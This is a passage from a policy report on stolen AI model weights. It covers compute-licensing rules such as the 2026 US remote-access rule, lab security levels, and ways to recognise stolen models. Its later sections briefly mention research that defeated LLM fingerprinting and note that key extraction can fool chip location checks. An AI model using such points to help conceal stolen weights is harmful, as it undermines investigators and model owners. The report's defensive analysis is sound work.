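Kurosaki expects customary law to move towards pure sovereignty, because countries with valuable models now need the protection the rule would give them. Support from the African Union's 55 members gives that position considerable weight. But countries with valuable models would also have to accept limits on their own spying, and countries without a leading model have a reason to want the option of stealing one. Kurosaki also reports that the United States has avoided taking a clear position and opposed a dedicated group on international law in the UN's new cyber forum. It is therefore too early to treat the theft of weights as unlawful in itself.

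Even the African Union's rule would leave gaps. It protects the state where the computers are, so if a foreign agency copied an American company's weights from a data centre in the Gulf, the Gulf state would have the clearest complaint. The rule also concerns unauthorised access by states, so it does not directly cover a private thief, or someone who runs the file months later in a third country without breaking into anything. A host state may then have no general duty under the Corfu rule to stop people running the copy, though it would have a duty to act if somebody used the copy for serious attacks on another state.

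Trade law fills part of this gap. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to let owners of trade secrets take legal action against people who dishonestly acquire or use those secrets. The agreement helps a developer that can find the thief and go to court, but it does not require governments to search for stolen weights.

### Are states already obliged to regulate AI?

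*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a much wider duty under international law to regulate AI, because it might cause human extinction. If this is right, a host government could not wait for a neighbour's warning before acting, and failing to supervise large training runs might itself be a breach.

The three lawyers begin with the precautionary principle. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The lawyers contend that the principle has spread to public health and dangerous technologies, and so covers AI. They also invoke the right to life, which obliges a state to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies. The European Court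 of Human Rights has held that this can require the state to regulate how dangerous activities are licensed, operated and supervised. The lawyers cite human rights bodies that have applied this duty when a state's activities cause harm abroad.

The first step in Druzin and colleagues' argument is the most doubtful, as some of the sources they cite show. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary law, and one of the scholars they cite confines it to the environment. The court's 2025 climate opinion supports them by making precaution part of due diligence, but it also concerns the environment. The court based its "stringent" standard on scientific agreement about the danger, and Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no such agreement about extinction by AI.

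The right to life is a stronger basis because it already binds states, but the case law supports the argument less than it needs. For threats to particular individuals, the European court has asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues point to a case about rising seas in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life 10 to 15 years away. The committee found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders who complained, but it did not find a violation of their right to life.

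Critics also object to the cost of regulation. They argue that it should wait until more is known, because AI's benefits are substantial and certain while the danger is speculative. The three lawyers answer that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. That is a good reason for a government to regulate, but it does not prove that the government is legally obliged to.

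The whole argument, if a court accepted it, would apply mainly to the companies training the most powerful models and the states that host them. It would hardly apply to a fraud gang using an open model. Druzin and colleagues also do not specify what form the regulation should take, so a government that accepted the duty would still have to decide which training runs need a licence, who must apply and what a data centre has to check.

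## Licensing large training runs and rented computing power

A government that wants to know about any large model being trained on its territory can require a licence before training starts. The licence may cover the training itself or the supply of chips and computing power for it. Most practical experience is with supply, and much of it comes from Southeast Asia, where data centres rent American chips to Chinese companies that are not allowed to buy them.

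A full scheme has seven steps. Officials register chips and data centres, set a threshold below which nobody has to apply, identify the real customer, add up the computing power of sites that work together, grant or refuse the licence, inspect, and penalise those who break the rules.

### How Chinese companies came to rent chips in Southeast Asia

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it began requiring a licence to ship such chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. But the 2023 rule did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export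 control agency, that computing as a service fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. It therefore seemed lawful for a Chinese company to rent the use of chips in Malaysia that it could not buy.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of these chips. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, but there was little reason to risk smuggling when renting appeared to be legal. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity would be accessed remotely by the end of 2026.

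In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and did not replace it for 18 months. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, reminded exporters that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located. It also told genuine data centre operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they already had.

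The host governments concentrated on smuggling. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit, with 30 days' notice, for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. A data centre that keeps its chips in Malaysia and rents them to a company in Shenzhen does not need this permit. Singapore used its ordinary criminal law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the machines would end up. Singapore's government had said that it was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export measures. The fraud charges did not depend on those measures, because lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore regardless of US export rules.

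### The American rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) announced it as a rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. The rule imposes two licence requirements that matter to host states.

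One rule applies everywhere outside the United States. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre later starts to serve such customers above the threshold, BIS treats the new use as a transfer, and the operator must obtain a licence even if somebody else imported the chips.

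The other requirement depends only on the destination. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only approved companies.

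There are two main exemptions. A data centre needs no licence for computing power used only by a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products in an online shop, though the arrangement must be reported to BIS. The five-country requirement does not apply when the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided the supplier files monthly reports.

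| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | Shipments already on their way at publication must arrive by now to count under the old rules |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that were already serving the restricted companies above the threshold need a licence to continue, or face "future export restrictions" |

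The rule is "interim final", so it binds people now, but BIS may revise it after reading the comments. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (3 December 2026) describes the same requirements.

This rule licenses the supply of computing power, not training itself. A Malaysian or American company could train the largest model in the world in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the data centre control would not require it to report this, as long as the work was not for a restricted company. But a supplier renting 800 chips to a Chinese company would need a licence even if the chips only answered customers' questions. A host state worried about dangerous training, whoever does it, has to write its own law, though it can borrow much of the American licensing system.

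### Registering chips and data centres

A government can register the chips or the buildings that house them. A chip register lists each chip's serial number, owner and address, and records each change of owner. Customs officers can add imported chips to the register at the border, but it will lack chips that arrived before it began, and owners may fail to report a resale.

A register of data centres is cheaper to run than a register of chips, because there are far fewer buildings and each already has a grid connection and a building permit. But an operator can understate what is inside, and the register contains no information about the tenants.

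The American rule produces something close to a chip register for part of the region. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers that use the exemption for American recipients must file a report by the first business day of the next month, listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its processing power, the quantity and the date. These reports go to the Commerce Department in Washington. Malaysia could ask for the same form at its own border with little extra work for the supplier, and would then know at least as much about the hardware in Johor as the department does.

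Governments can also approve a data centre in advance and let it receive chips without a separate licence for each order. The United States set up such a scheme in BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) and abolished it in the November rule. Advance approval rewards operators that invest in security and spares officials a great deal of paperwork. The danger is that an approved site may change owners or take on new tenants without officials reviewing it again.

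### Setting the threshold

A government can set a licensing threshold based on the total computation in a training run, measured in FLOP, or on the speed of the chips that a customer may use. Total computation is closer to what a government wants to control, but a data centre knows it only after the run ends, unless the customer truthfully describes its plans. The data centre already knows how many chips it is renting out when it signs the contract.

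BIS chose speed. Its unit is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

**989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP per H100**

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96**

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold at 758 H100s, and National Law Review arrives at the same number. At the realistic speed used earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, 758 H100s would do about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is roughly as much compute as the Marin run used, and a little over half of what DeepSeek-R1 used.

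A limit set in TPP works better for new hardware than a simple limit on the number of chips. Just 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips are enough to exceed the TPP limit. At the speed Nvidia measured in its own large test of that generation, they would do about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, not far from the H100 figure.

The limit of 758 H100s is low by earlier standards. The abandoned 2025 framework would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit is also about a quarter of the 3,200 H100s needed to do 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, the level at which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish would start regulating large developers. A low limit catches smaller and more efficient training runs and makes cheating harder to hide. It also covers many businesses that have no interest in training models, since 758 H100s could equally well run 47 copies of a model with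 a trillion weights.

However, a limit on computing speed does not restrict how long a training run can last. A company that stayed just under the limit could reach DeepSeek-R1's total in about five months and 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year. It would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so waiting is not a practical way to match today's largest runs. A host state could cover the slower runs by also limiting the total FLOP that one customer buys in a year, which a data centre can calculate from its invoices.

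### Identifying the real customer

The customer named on a contract for computing power may be a reseller, a subsidiary or a newly registered company. A host state can accept that name, require the data centre to find out who owns the customer, or require it to find out who benefits from the work. Each test reveals more than the one before but is harder to apply honestly.

Megaspeed shows why the name is not enough. The Singapore-based company split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and became one of Nvidia's biggest customers in the region, buying about $2 billion worth of chips by October 2025. By then, American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get round the export rules, and Singapore's police had opened an inquiry. Nvidia said that it had found no sign of diverted chips and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Even if both statements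 are true, they don't establish who was using the chips. A chip that stays in a data centre in Malaysia has not been diverted in the old sense, even if its only user is a company in China that logs in remotely.

The November rule covers both ownership and benefit. Data centres must check whether persons in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of their customers, and chip sellers must obtain the results from the data centres they supply. National Law Review describes this as diligence "two layers deep", because the seller must know its customer's customers. If a data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

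This presumption is the cleverest part of the scheme because it counts a seller's failure to ask about customers against it, whereas under ordinary rules a seller is often safer if it asks nothing. American officials cannot enter a building in Johor and demand the customer list, but Nvidia or a server maker can ask for it and refuse to sell.

Ownership is still hard to trace through shell companies, trusts and friendly investors, and governments do not always want to know who the owners are. A separate American rule would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. BIS suspended it in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Data centres have little reason to build expensive systems to apply an ownership test that a government can suspend for a year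 during trade negotiations.

The test of who benefits has the opposite problem, because it covers so many customers. Holland & Knight point out that the licence requirement extends to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one. Read literally, this could cover a Singaporean firm that rents a thousand chips and sells a translation service to a bank in Shanghai. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests more practical questions, including who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether the use has changed since the chips were installed. A data centre operator can ask these questions of a customer that wants hundreds of chips for months, but it would be impractical to ask everyone who rents one chip for an afternoon.

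A host state has an advantage over the United States here because it can require a passport, company record or bank account from the customer directly, compare them with its own tax files, and prosecute anyone who lies.

### Adding up linked sites

If the limit applied to each building separately, a customer that wanted 3,000 H100s could rent 750 in each of four buildings. The November rule therefore counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities connected by a network so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, even if the sites are far apart.

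This works when one company owns all the sites. It is less clear what happens if a customer rents 750 chips from each of four unrelated companies and connects them itself to train over the internet, as described earlier. The four data centres might in fact be linked during training, but none of their owners would know about the other three. BIS can presume knowledge when an operator refuses to answer a question, but it would have difficulty presuming that an operator knows who its competitors' customers are.

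A host state could total rented computing power by customer instead of by site. Every data centre would report rentals above some modest number, perhaps 100 H100s, to one national office, which would add them up under each customer's ultimate owner. This would reveal customers who spread their rentals across several data centres, but the office would then hold a list of who is computing on what scale, which business rivals and foreign spies would want. The totals would also cover only rentals within the country, so neighbouring countries' offices would have to exchange their lists.

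### Granting or refusing the licence

Licensing rules need a standard for deciding complete applications. They could require officials to refuse unless the applicant proves a special case, to approve unless they find a danger, or to judge each case on its merits. Automatic rules are quick to apply and leave little room for bribery, but they treat a cancer hospital and an arms manufacturer alike. Case-by-case review can distinguish between them, but it is slow and its results are hard for applicants to predict, which favours companies with good lawyers.

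The United States reviews applications under both new requirements case by case. According to National Law Review, officials reviewing applications for the five named countries consider American security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A host government that runs a credible licensing system may therefore get chips for its data centres more easily, which is probably the best self-interested reason for Malaysia or Thailand to build one.

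The United States is not entirely consistent in applying these ideas. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case licences for sales of chips such as the H200 to China itself, with checks against unauthorised remote access. The H200 has the same TPP rating as the H100. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to own such a chip in China while a data centre operator in Johor is still waiting for permission to rent it a similar one.

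Exemptions can spare most applicants the licensing procedure, but applicants can also abuse them, because the chips that run a recommender system can train a language model once someone loads different software. BIS has tried to prevent this by exempting only systems designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things, not systems that generate new content. Online shops increasingly use generative models to write their suggestions, so the exemption may be narrower in practice than it appears.

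The conditions of a training licence matter at least as much as the decision whether to grant it. A host state could require the developer to state the planned FLOP and the final owner of the weights, protect the weights file, test the model for dangerous abilities before release, and report any large change of plan. The state could then check whether the developer keeps these commitments, and would have clear grounds to withdraw the licence if it breaks them. The American rule does not require the supplier to provide any information about the tenant's model, because its purpose is to keep computing power away from certain companies altogether.

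### Inspecting

Inspectors can check records, hardware or the computation itself. Contracts, invoices and login records are the cheapest to check and show who paid for how many chips, but the operator writes them, and a dishonest operator can keep a second, false set for inspectors. Inspectors can visit with a list of serial numbers to confirm that the registered chips are still in their racks, provided they are competent and arrive without warning. Examining the computation would establish what the chips are being used for, but it could expose a customer's trade secrets or patients' records. Inspectors can learn a lot from less intrusive data, such as how many chips one customer uses together and for how many weeks without a break.

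Chips can also help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only the chip's own secret key can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go out and back:

**greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2**

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there, and no software can shorten that. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. The method also can't distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Johor, across a narrow strait, unless the servers are very close and the connections very good. A thief who extracts the secret key can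 also have another machine answer in the chip's place.

Location checks would have made the trade in smuggled chips much harder to hide, but they do nothing about renting. A chip in Johor rented to a Chinese customer is at its registered location, so it would pass every check.

After the Corfu judgment, no state can assume a right to investigate on another's territory, so inspectors must come from the host government or have its permission. The US government has settled for information passed on by chip sellers. This is much better than nothing, but sellers have less influence after delivery, because an operator that already has all the chips it wants for the next three years can ignore their requests for information.

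### Penalising

Under American export law, companies can face civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, and people who break the law deliberately can go to prison. These penalties are effective against companies with assets or staff in the United States. For a foreign data centre, the more serious threat is that BIS can put it on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Few data centres could stay competitive without new American chips. But listing would not deter a shell company that needed only one shipment.

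The host state can disconnect the customer, withdraw the operator's permit, seize the hardware or prosecute those who lied, as Singapore set out to do. Disconnection should come first, because a training run that continues during two years of court hearings will finish long before the verdict. Officials should distinguish between operators that took part in the deception and operators that the customer deceived. If both lose their permits, an operator that discovers a customer's false identity has a strong reason not to report it.

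The American rule handles past conduct badly. Besides setting new requirements, BIS states that the 2023 rule *always* covered exports on behalf of a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Companies that broke the rule as BIS now reads it "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Morrison Foerster call such statements contestable, and National Law Review mocks them. Operators had been told that computing as a service was outside the regulations, and as recently as May that they could go on using their chips. Some operators will disclose violations in the hope of leniency, and others will decide it is safer to leave as few records as possible.

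A better penalty clause would start from a published date, and the same rule contains one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier shipping chips without a licence must now tell the recipient that a licence will be needed if it later serves restricted companies above the threshold. An operator that has received this notice cannot claim it was not told.

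### Objections to the American rule

Supporters see the rule as overdue. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), published by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, committee chair John Moolenaar said that China had exploited the gap "for years" and that the new rule would help protect America's lead in AI. The rule's stated rationale is that restricted companies could use rented computing power for models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A government that refuses to sell chips for that reason would seem to have the same reason to restrict renting them.

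Host states still have grounds to object. The rule restricts which customers a Malaysian company may serve in Malaysia, under a law that no Malaysian voted for. BIS also says that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tougher licensing or a lower status in its export control system. The United States answers that a seller may attach conditions to its goods, and a buyer who dislikes them can buy elsewhere. This is a fair answer for chips sold after 19 November, but a poor one for chips that a data centre bought earlier under different conditions. Buyers also have few other sources of chips this good.

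The rule may also go beyond what American law allows. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of it. Its reason is that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access, and Congress did not pass it. BIS can reply that it is still regulating goods, because it requires the licence when a chip's use changes. A host government would be unwise to build its own system on the assumption that American courts will accept that argument.

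At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, 758 H100s bring in about $13 million a year in rent, while a full 45-megawatt site with 32,000 H100s could bring in $560 million. An operator that built such a site for Chinese tenants may now rent them only about 2.4 per cent of it without a licence. It has to find other customers for the rest or hope that BIS approves its licence application. Demand for AI computing is strong in most of the world, so many operators will probably find replacements, though perhaps at lower rents. The loss is greatest for places that borrowed to build power lines and substations for this trade.

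Critics who want a stricter policy object to gaps in the rule. It covers only data centres outside the United States. A chip in Virginia has never been exported, so the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting it, as National Law Review points out. American authorities can search a building in Virginia under their own law, but the rule gives them no licence application to review before the chip is rented. The rule also does not cover chips that China makes without American technology. It raises the cost of large-scale computing for Chinese companies but is unlikely to cut off their access.

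Finally, the rule appears to favour American firms. An American-owned data centre in Johor can receive chips without the new destination licence, while a Malaysian-owned one has to apply for it. In return, BIS requires monthly reports, and WilmerHale notes that American operators are still subject to the separate limit on serving restricted companies. Washington can also punish a company more easily if it is based in the United States. But a Malaysian operator that offered to file the same reports would still need the licence, so security does not fully explain the difference. Malaysia could test this during the comment period by proposing the same treatment for any operator under a sound national licensing scheme, whoever owns it.

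## Responding when stolen weights reach the territory

Licences for large training runs have no effect on a stolen model, which is already trained. Two rented servers are enough to run the copy, so the host state will probably first hear about it from abroad. Its options then depend on criminal laws and police agreements that governments mostly wrote for other kinds of stolen data.

### How well laboratories guard their weights

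RAND (2024) divides the attackers a developer might face into five groups, from amateurs to the richest states, and sets a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
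| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20 per cent chance of exploiting one kind of software weakness, and the most capable state more than an 80 per cent chance. It intended its security levels as guidelines, so no inspector certifies that a laboratory has reached one.

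On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL3), citing two people familiar with security assessments of the companies. At that level they could probably keep out a criminal gang but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Daily Sabah notes that Reuters could not verify the report, but other evidence is consistent with it. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' defences, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures were not enough against sophisticated insiders or advanced state-backed hackers.

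According to the Greek news site Protothema, Anthropic replied that countering such attackers needs more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Protothema reported.

Anthropic has also accepted some delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better, and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the decision. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had earlier that year reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing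 access to systems that hold weights. Rosen warns that stronger measures, such as cutting systems off from outside networks, would slow development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, holds that governments should require laboratories to do more, and a good argument for her view is that a company that adopts such measures alone may fall behind its competitors.

SL5 is still some years away. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for a task force that includes security staff from the leading laboratories. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, a developer would keep its most valuable weights in an enclave, a closed part of its network inside a single building, with no connection to the internet. Only approved and signed software could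 run there, and two people would have to authorise critical operations.

The draft would also physically limit how fast data can leave the enclave, in case every other defence fails. The draft's summary gives no speed, but at one megabit a second, for example, a file the size of Kimi K3's would take about 139 days to leave, instead of a few hours. Such a limit could also make it impractical to train a model across distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and they find that today's AI chips lack some of the protection SL5 requires.

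### What thieves are known to have taken

Nobody has yet publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to the Israeli news site ynet. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying leaves the original in place, so a victim may not notice the theft, and one that does has commercial reasons to keep quiet. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes the theft of intellectual property in an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre. The consultants who learned of the attack did not name the company or say what it lost.

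The breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026 are better documented. In the first, which the company discovered on 6 October, intruders reached account and billing information as well as some customers' datasets, access credentials and incomplete models, as Claims Journal reports. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) specifies that the incomplete models were unfinished model weights. On 24 October, intruders got into development machines that an outside cloud company hosted for Fireworks. They obtained datasets and other AI-related data, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

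杨 adds that the attackers belonged to a criminal group that wanted to resell access to AI models at other people's expense, so they may have taken the weights only incidentally. The published details do not identify the unfinished models. Still, a host state could plausibly face a similar case, in which an ordinary criminal group holds a file whose value it may not understand, taken from a company that most police forces have never heard of.

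Stolen access to a model is much easier to remedy than stolen weights. In 2026 a few contractors used Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without permission for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody had taken the weights. Three researchers in India got into some OpenAI users' accounts in less than three days, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They reported the flaw, and OpenAI revoked the affected access.

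### The victim reports the theft

Suppose a Californian developer discovers that someone has copied its best model, and traces of the copy lead to a data centre in Southeast Asia. Someone has to tell the authorities, but the law does not always require anyone to do so.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), on the payments news site The Paypers. But California counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a thief who quietly runs the model for a year might never trigger the duty to report. The Californian law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP,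 and most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less, by Kaplan's account.

These laws apply to developers, but a company such as Fireworks holds weights that belong to its customers. Notion, a software company that uses Fireworks, heard of the incident on 2 November, nine days after the second breach. Fireworks took four more days to tell Notion that intruders might have reached its customers' data. Most stolen models could cross several borders in that time.

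A better rule would require anyone who stores the weights of a powerful model to report a suspected theft within a day or two, even if nobody has been hurt. Developers can fairly object that early reports are often wrong and may leak to competitors. Confidential reporting, with a second report once the facts are clearer, would largely answer this objection.

### The state of origin alerts the host

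Neither state's law obliges officials to pass the warning on to a foreign government. If the United States decides to do so, its best existing channel is the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but not China, Russia or India. Each member must keep a contact point open day and night for urgent requests from the others.

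The UN Cybercrime Convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, would create a similar network open to every country. About 70 states, including China and Russia but not the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Signing does not oblige a state to carry out the convention, which takes effect only 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The Budapest Convention needed five ratifications and still took more than two and a half years to come into force, so a host state should not plan on having the UN network soon.

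Human rights groups, technology companies and other critics argue that the UN treaty's safeguards are too weak. The treaty allows governments to request electronic evidence for any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some governments punish peaceful critics that severely. A host state can join the treaty and refuse abusive requests, which the treaty permits, though a small country may find it hard to refuse a powerful neighbour.

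An alert is useful only if it is specific. The state of origin should give the host the date of the theft, the suspected machines and some means of recognising the model, and ask the host to preserve the evidence before anyone confronts the suspects. It may hesitate to reveal this much, because that could expose its intelligence sources or tip off a complicit government. It may then send a vague warning, which gives the host little to act on and an easy excuse for doing nothing.

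### Recognising the copy

The quickest way to check whether a file is a copy of the stolen weights is to compare hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and two different files almost never produce the same one. The developer can send the hash of its weights without revealing the weights. If the hashes match, the file is a copy. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so this test misses copies that a thief has fine-tuned or stored in a more compact format.

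Other tests can recognise an altered copy. They differ mainly in whether investigators have the suspect's weights or can only ask the model questions.

Investigators who have both the original weights and the suspected copy can check for a shared origin. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately end up with weights that do not line up, even if they learned from the same data. A fine-tuned copy keeps traces of the original's starting numbers. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely the observed similarity would be if two models had started separately. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. They also developed a version for copies that someone has tried to disguise, but it lacks the same mathematical guarantee.

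If investigators can only send prompts to the suspect model, they can compare its answers with those of the original. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, checked whether two models chose the same next word more often than unrelated models do. In tests on more than 600 models, this method found 80 to 90 per cent of the models that were derived from another. Of the models it flagged as derived, 5 to 10 per cent were not.

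Those errors would matter much more if police tested every model in the country. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated models, and a government applies it to 1,000 models, one of which is stolen. The government should expect about ten false alarms and has a fair chance of missing the stolen model. The test is much more useful after a tip, when there are only two or three suspect models. The largest models that Nikolić and colleagues tested had four billion weights, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model, so the error rates may differ for the models that matter most.

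A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training its model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. This works well against a careless thief, but Nasery and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, defeated ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the models useful. An investigator can therefore treat the planted answer as strong evidence if it appears, but its absence proves little.

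Someone also has to compare the suspect file with the original weights. If the host's police send the file to the Californian developer and it turns out not to be a copy, they will have given a local company's trade secrets to a competitor. If the developer sends its weights to the host, it creates another copy to guard. A laboratory that both governments trust could hold the two files on a machine with no network connection and report only the result. The governments would do well to choose the laboratory in advance, because agreeing will be harder once a particular company has been accused.

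### Preserving the evidence and stopping the model

Under the Budapest Convention, one party can ask another to order a data centre to keep specified data. The data must then be kept for at least 60 days, so that the requesting party has time to submit a formal request. Parties must also give their own authorities the power to search computers, copy what they find, and remove the original data or make it inaccessible. The UN convention has similar provisions.

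An order to preserve data does not stop the thief from running the model, which could continue for the whole 60 days unless the host state makes a second order to disconnect the machines. Switching the machines off immediately would destroy the evidence that exists only in their working memory. Police should first record what is running and copy the storage, then cut the connection, preferably within hours. In a rented data centre, they should take only the suspect's machines, since the others may belong to a hospital or a bank.

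The thief may still have other copies after investigators recover the file. Records of outgoing data are therefore at least as useful as the seized disks, because they may help investigators trace a copy to another country. No treaty requires that country to search for the copy and delete it.

To get the evidence for its own investigation, the state of origin normally has to request mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state's authorities collect evidence for another's. In 2014 the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention found that replies typically took six to 24 months. A host state may also refuse if it believes helping would harm its sovereignty or security. A joint investigation would be faster, but it requires more trust than the United States has with some countries that host large data centres.

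### Trying or extraditing the suspects

The person who broke in is the easiest to charge, because every party to the Budapest Convention must make unauthorised access to a computer a crime. But the treaty does not require states to punish people for merely holding or running stolen data. If an intruder in one country sells the weights to a company in another, the buyer may have committed no computer crime.

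The UN convention may narrow this gap. It requires states to punish people who knowingly acquire or use the proceeds of a cybercrime, and its definition of property includes intangible assets. A prosecutor could argue that stolen weights are such proceeds. The convention is not yet in force, so no court has ruled on this argument under it. A government that wants certainty should make it an offence under its own law to possess or run model weights knowing that they were stolen.

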